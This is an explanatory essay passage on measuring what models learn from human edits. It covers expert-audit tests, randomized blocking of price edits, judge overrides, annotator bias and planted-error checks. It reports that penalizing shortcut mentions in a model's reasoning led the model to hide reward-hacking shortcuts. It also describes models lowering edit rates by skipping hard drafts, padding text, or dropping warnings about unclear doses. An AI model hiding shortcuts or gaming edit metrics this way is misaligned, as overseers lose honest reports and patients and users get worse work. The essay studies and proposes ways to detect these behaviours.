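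Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, but the comparison makes the penalty a convincing explanation for the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

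Edits can have a similar effect even when the editor makes no mistakes. Suppose a scribe program drafts "Dose not clearly audible, please check." The doctor checks, enters 500 milligrams and deletes the warning because it doesn't belong in a finished note. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the program on a note with a dose and no warning. Preference optimization also makes the warning less likely. After training on enough of these edits, the program may still fail to recognize a dose in the audio but write a guess without a warning.

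Google's penalty acted on reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, while the doctor's edit acts on the draft itself, and the effects could differ greatly in size. The effect of the doctor's edits is also easier to prevent. The software can show warnings next to the draft instead of inside it, and the company can leave them out of both the edit distance and the preference pairs. Doctors could then clear a warning without teaching the program to stop giving it.

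## How to find out what a model has learned from edits

If a scribe program stops warning doctors about unclear doses, its edit log won't show whether it now hears doses better or has only learned to guess them. To find out, a company must collect data that the log leaves out, such as later outcomes, the results of unedited drafts, or work that people did without a draft.

### Testing whether editors know more than the model

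A planner who uses only the model's inputs can't distinguish two weeks in which those inputs are the same. Any difference between the planner's figures for the two weeks is then noise. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turn this idea into a test:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are the same, or nearly the same.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human judgments.
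3. Compare the judgments with the actual outcomes, before and after the swaps.
4. Repeat the random swaps many times. If the original judgments nearly always fit the outcomes better, the people knew something that isn't in the inputs.

Suppose the shop's model predicts 100 in two ordinary weeks with identical inputs. The planner changes this to 110 in the first week and, after a phone call about a large order, to 150 in the second. The shop sells 100 and 140. The planner's squared errors add up to 10² + 10² = 200, but swapping the two figures would raise the total to 50² + 30² = 3,400. A single pair could be luck, but if the planner had no extra information, each swap would be as likely to reduce the error as to increase it, and ten swaps out of ten would increase it only about once in 1,000 tries. The test detects whether the planner had extra information, not whether the forecasts were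 accurate, so a planner who forecasts 10 too many every week can still pass.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Physicians decided whom to admit, and a standard risk score rated the same patients on nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the physicians, and would have missed almost no additional serious cases. Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine characteristics, swapping the two patients' admission decisions would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in only 2. The physicians may have asked about things the score leaves out, such as blood thinners.

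Passing this test means that the editors know something useful, but edits that rely on information missing from the input are ungrounded. A company that trains on edits should first add that information to the input, for instance by giving the forecasting model a list of large orders.

The method needs many matching cases, and no two recordings of a doctor's visit are the same. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical cases with cases that a whole class of models can't tell apart. They look for a group of cases, S, in which every model f in the class satisfies

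$$|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

Here X is the input, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. The covariance, Cov, is close to zero when a model's predictions don't rise and fall with the outcome. If the human judgments do rise and fall with the outcome inside such a group, they contain information that none of the models captures.

The researchers tried this with eight leading programs for reading chest X-rays. Overall, three radiologists were about as good as the programs at recognizing a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight programs reported the condition in 148 of the 500 X-rays, so they couldn't distinguish the patients in that group who had it from those who didn't. One radiologist cleared 42.9% of the patients in the group who didn't have the condition and recognized it in 84.0% of those who did.

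These percentages imply that the panel of five other radiologists who set the right answers found the condition in 106 of the 148 patients. The programs were therefore right about 106 patients and this radiologist about 107. The radiologist had useful information, but replacing the programs' answers with the radiologist's would have added only one correct answer. Unlike the emergency physicians, though, the radiologists were given only what the programs were given, so a better program could in principle learn what they noticed.

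Both tests are harder to interpret if the human decision affects the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which applies the first test to college advisers, points out that an adviser's actions may predict students' later results without improving them, since bad advice also changes results.

### Blocking edits at random

To find out whether edits help, a company can sometimes ignore a random selection of them and compare the results. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, did this with prices. Its algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialize in a category can lower the price further. They may know about a new fashion before it appears in the algorithm's data, but they choose the same discount for every country, even where demand differs.

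*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked these changes for randomly chosen groups of similar products. The managers in the first experiment didn't know about the blocking, so they couldn't adjust their behavior. The table shows the effect of blocking on the products whose prices managers wanted to change.

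| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,897 | About 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

To limit its risk, Zalando included in the first experiment only the half of managers' price changes that it expected to do worst, judging by predicted profit margins. From that experiment alone, the company might have concluded that managers should not change prices. The second experiment covered the whole range of products. Blocking the more promising half of the changes reduced profit. Blocking the less promising half seemed to increase it, though that increase could be due to chance. The company could therefore use its predictions to decide which changes to allow.

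Two weeks may be too short to show the full value of a price cut. If a manager lowers the price of winter boots to clear stock, part of the benefit comes at the end of the season.

It would also be wrong to block many edits, such as the correction of a wrong dose in a patient's record, just to measure their effect. Blocking edits to sales forecasts is usually unnecessary, because regressing sales on past adjustments shows how much they helped.

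### When some outcomes are missing

If a company can't block edits, it may be able to learn from differences between editors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses such differences between judges in an American city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones.

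A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, they ask what would have happened if the judge had instead released the 70 with the lowest risk scores. But the judge detained some of those 70, so nobody can observe how they would have behaved if released.

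The court assigns cases almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and the researchers use this to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose that among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct by 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it by 12%. Extending a straight line through these two points gives an estimate of 14% if a judge released everyone in the group.

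By this method, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm at the same release rate. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of information it lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance use and finances. If editors differ this much, a model trained on everyone's edits will mostly learn from people who make the drafts worse.

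The estimate depends heavily on the near-random assignment. Without it or any assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98%. The comparison also assumes that judges care only about preventing misconduct. The law requires this of them, and the results were similar for several definitions of misconduct, but few editors have such a clear goal. A software company could try the same approach by assigning code to reviewers at random, since bugs show up in use only if a reviewer approves the code.

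### Separating one editor's habits from a shared standard

A model can do well on a test partly because the same people produced the training data and the test answers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) checked for this in three datasets of examples by paid writers. Developers usually test on randomly chosen examples, so the same writers appear in both the training and test data. Geva and colleagues instead tested on examples from writers whose work was kept out of training. On a dataset of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for groups of five such writers than on random test sets of the same size.

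Unfamiliar writers might simply have written harder questions. To check, the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10 to 30% of each writer's examples into the training data. In two of the collections, accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so those examples weren't especially hard. Accuracy hardly changed in the third collection, which had about 400,000 examples from 380 writers. The researchers used BERT, which is very small by current standards, and newer models may depend less on writers' habits.

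With an edit log, a company would train on some editors' records and test on other editors' records. A model that had copied one planner's habit of adding 10 would do badly on the records of a planner who doesn't add anything. The choice of training editors matters too. In *Cascading Biases* (2022), models that learned from writers who took shortcuts usually did worse on other people's examples than models that learned from randomly chosen writers. But a lower score on other users' edits is no problem for an email assistant that is supposed to learn Ana's taste.

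A more direct check is to have several people edit the same draft. If only one of three planners adds 10, that is probably the planner's habit. But sharing a draft makes editors agree more, as it did with the cancer doctors' replies, so some editors should write their own version before they see the draft.

Many companies have only one expert's decision on each case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much experts would agree from such data by training a model to predict their decisions. The researchers pick out cases where the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%, then check that the prediction doesn't depend on just one or a few experts. They train a second model on the experts' decisions for cases that pass both tests and on recorded outcomes for the rest.

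They tried this on 46,544 calls to a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania. The recorded outcome was whether the child went into foster care within two years, but staff also want to find children who need other kinds of help. Adding the experts' decisions made the model better at finding families who later received services, and it remained about as good at predicting foster care.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this assumption by having 20 simulated experts choose which emergency patients get priority, using real patient data. In the table, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by need.

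| Simulated bias | Outcomes only | Outcomes and expert agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts refuse priority to every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts refuse it to 80% of the women who need it | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All experts refuse it to every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The experts' decisions were useful until they all shared the same bias. A company whose planners all add 10 would have the same problem. It would need the sales figures to detect the bias, because testing on new planners or asking several planners to edit the same draft would not reveal it.

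### Detecting a model that avoids edits

A lower edit rate is hard to interpret unless the company knows which errors its editors miss. To find out, it can add known errors to carefully checked drafts and mix those drafts into the editors' ordinary work, as long as someone removes any remaining errors before anyone uses the text. Independent experts can then count the same kinds of error in drafts from the old and new models.

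| Errors per 1,000 drafts | Share that editors catch | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled drug names | 90% | 50 | 20 |
| Missing allergies | 20% | 50 | 65 |
| All errors | – | 100 | 85 |
| Errors that editors correct | – | 55 | 31 |
| Errors left in the notes | – | 45 | 54 |

The new model makes fewer errors and needs fewer corrections, but more errors end up in patients' records. Training on edits could have caused this, but so could any other difference between the models. A fairer comparison would use two copies of the same model, with only one trained on the edit log.

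*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI programs that review scientific papers by planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best program found 71 of them, and the seven that no program found were all omissions. Doctors who edit model outputs may overlook omissions too, so a test that contained only wrong words would overstate how well they catch errors.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes an error-free copy of each paper to count false alarms. It also spreads 12 errors over three other copies, so that no copy has an unrealistic number of errors. Even so, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones a model makes by itself.

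Editors may also check less once they trust a model. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with an AI program that checked briefs containing nine financial figures each. The program let no wrong figures through when it was told the drafts' true error rate. When it was told the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. People may react less sharply, but a company should still repeat its test after editors are used to a new model.

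Lijo also proposes comparing finished work by people who had a draft with finished work by people who didn't. An auditor who doesn't know which is which looks for errors, and the difference is

$$\delta = \Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{draft}) - \Pr(\text{error} \mid \text{no draft})$$

If 11% of edited notes contain an error and 8% of notes written from scratch do, δ is 3 percentage points. If the drafts save 18 minutes per note, they are worth using only when an error takes less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with later. A new model that lowers the edit rate but raises δ does not produce better drafts. However, the auditor may overlook the same errors as the editors, and measuring δ requires people to write some notes from scratch, which is the work the drafts were supposed to save.

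Withholding some drafts also shows how strongly drafts influence people. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. A company that saw only the cases with recommendations could mistake this influence for agreement.

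Some ways of avoiding edits show up in simple counts. When the email assistant stopped drafting difficult replies, its edit rate fell from 30% to 17%. Users edited 10 of its 60 drafts, but they also wrote 40 replies themselves. If those 40 are counted as drafts the user had to rewrite, the edit rate rises to 50%.

The company should also count clarifying questions, which Cursor's agent learned to ask instead of making risky edits. It should track message length too, because a model can lower its edit distance per word by adding harmless sentences. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, studies of AI-drafted replies commonly track length along with edit distance. These counts alone can't show that a model is avoiding edits, since a question may be necessary and a longer reply may be better, so somebody still has to read a sample of the outputs.

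### What to record while people edit

Many of these checks would be easier if the software recorded why people made each change. Planners who had a box for notes used it too irregularly to be much help, so a few buttons may work better, such as "wrong", "new information", "style" and "required by someone else". The "new information" button would help developers filter out ungrounded edits. But people may not always choose the true reason, especially if their boss can see their choice.

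Choosing a reason for each change takes time, even with a button. If a doctor edits 20 notes a day, makes five changes in each and needs three seconds to choose a reason, this adds five minutes a day. That is more than the time to edit another note, which averaged 4.5 minutes in a simulation cited by *For the record*. Asking about a random tenth of the changes would take only 30 seconds a day.

The software can record how long an edit took and which parts of the draft appeared on the screen without asking the editor anything. A long edit may only mean that the editor was interrupted, and editors don't necessarily read everything on the screen. But if a note came back unchanged and the doctor never scrolled to the medication list, the developer shouldn't treat the list as approved. These records also raise a privacy problem, since the translation editors' actions identified them much more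 reliably than their texts did. Keeping only the total time for each part of the draft would reveal less.

Outcomes arrive later, so each record needs an identifier that lets the company add a sales figure, a bug report or a correction by the patient's next doctor. For texts that never get such an outcome, the company can pay a second person to check a random sample in full, including drafts that nobody edited. If it checked one note in 50, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day would have about two checked in a five-day week.
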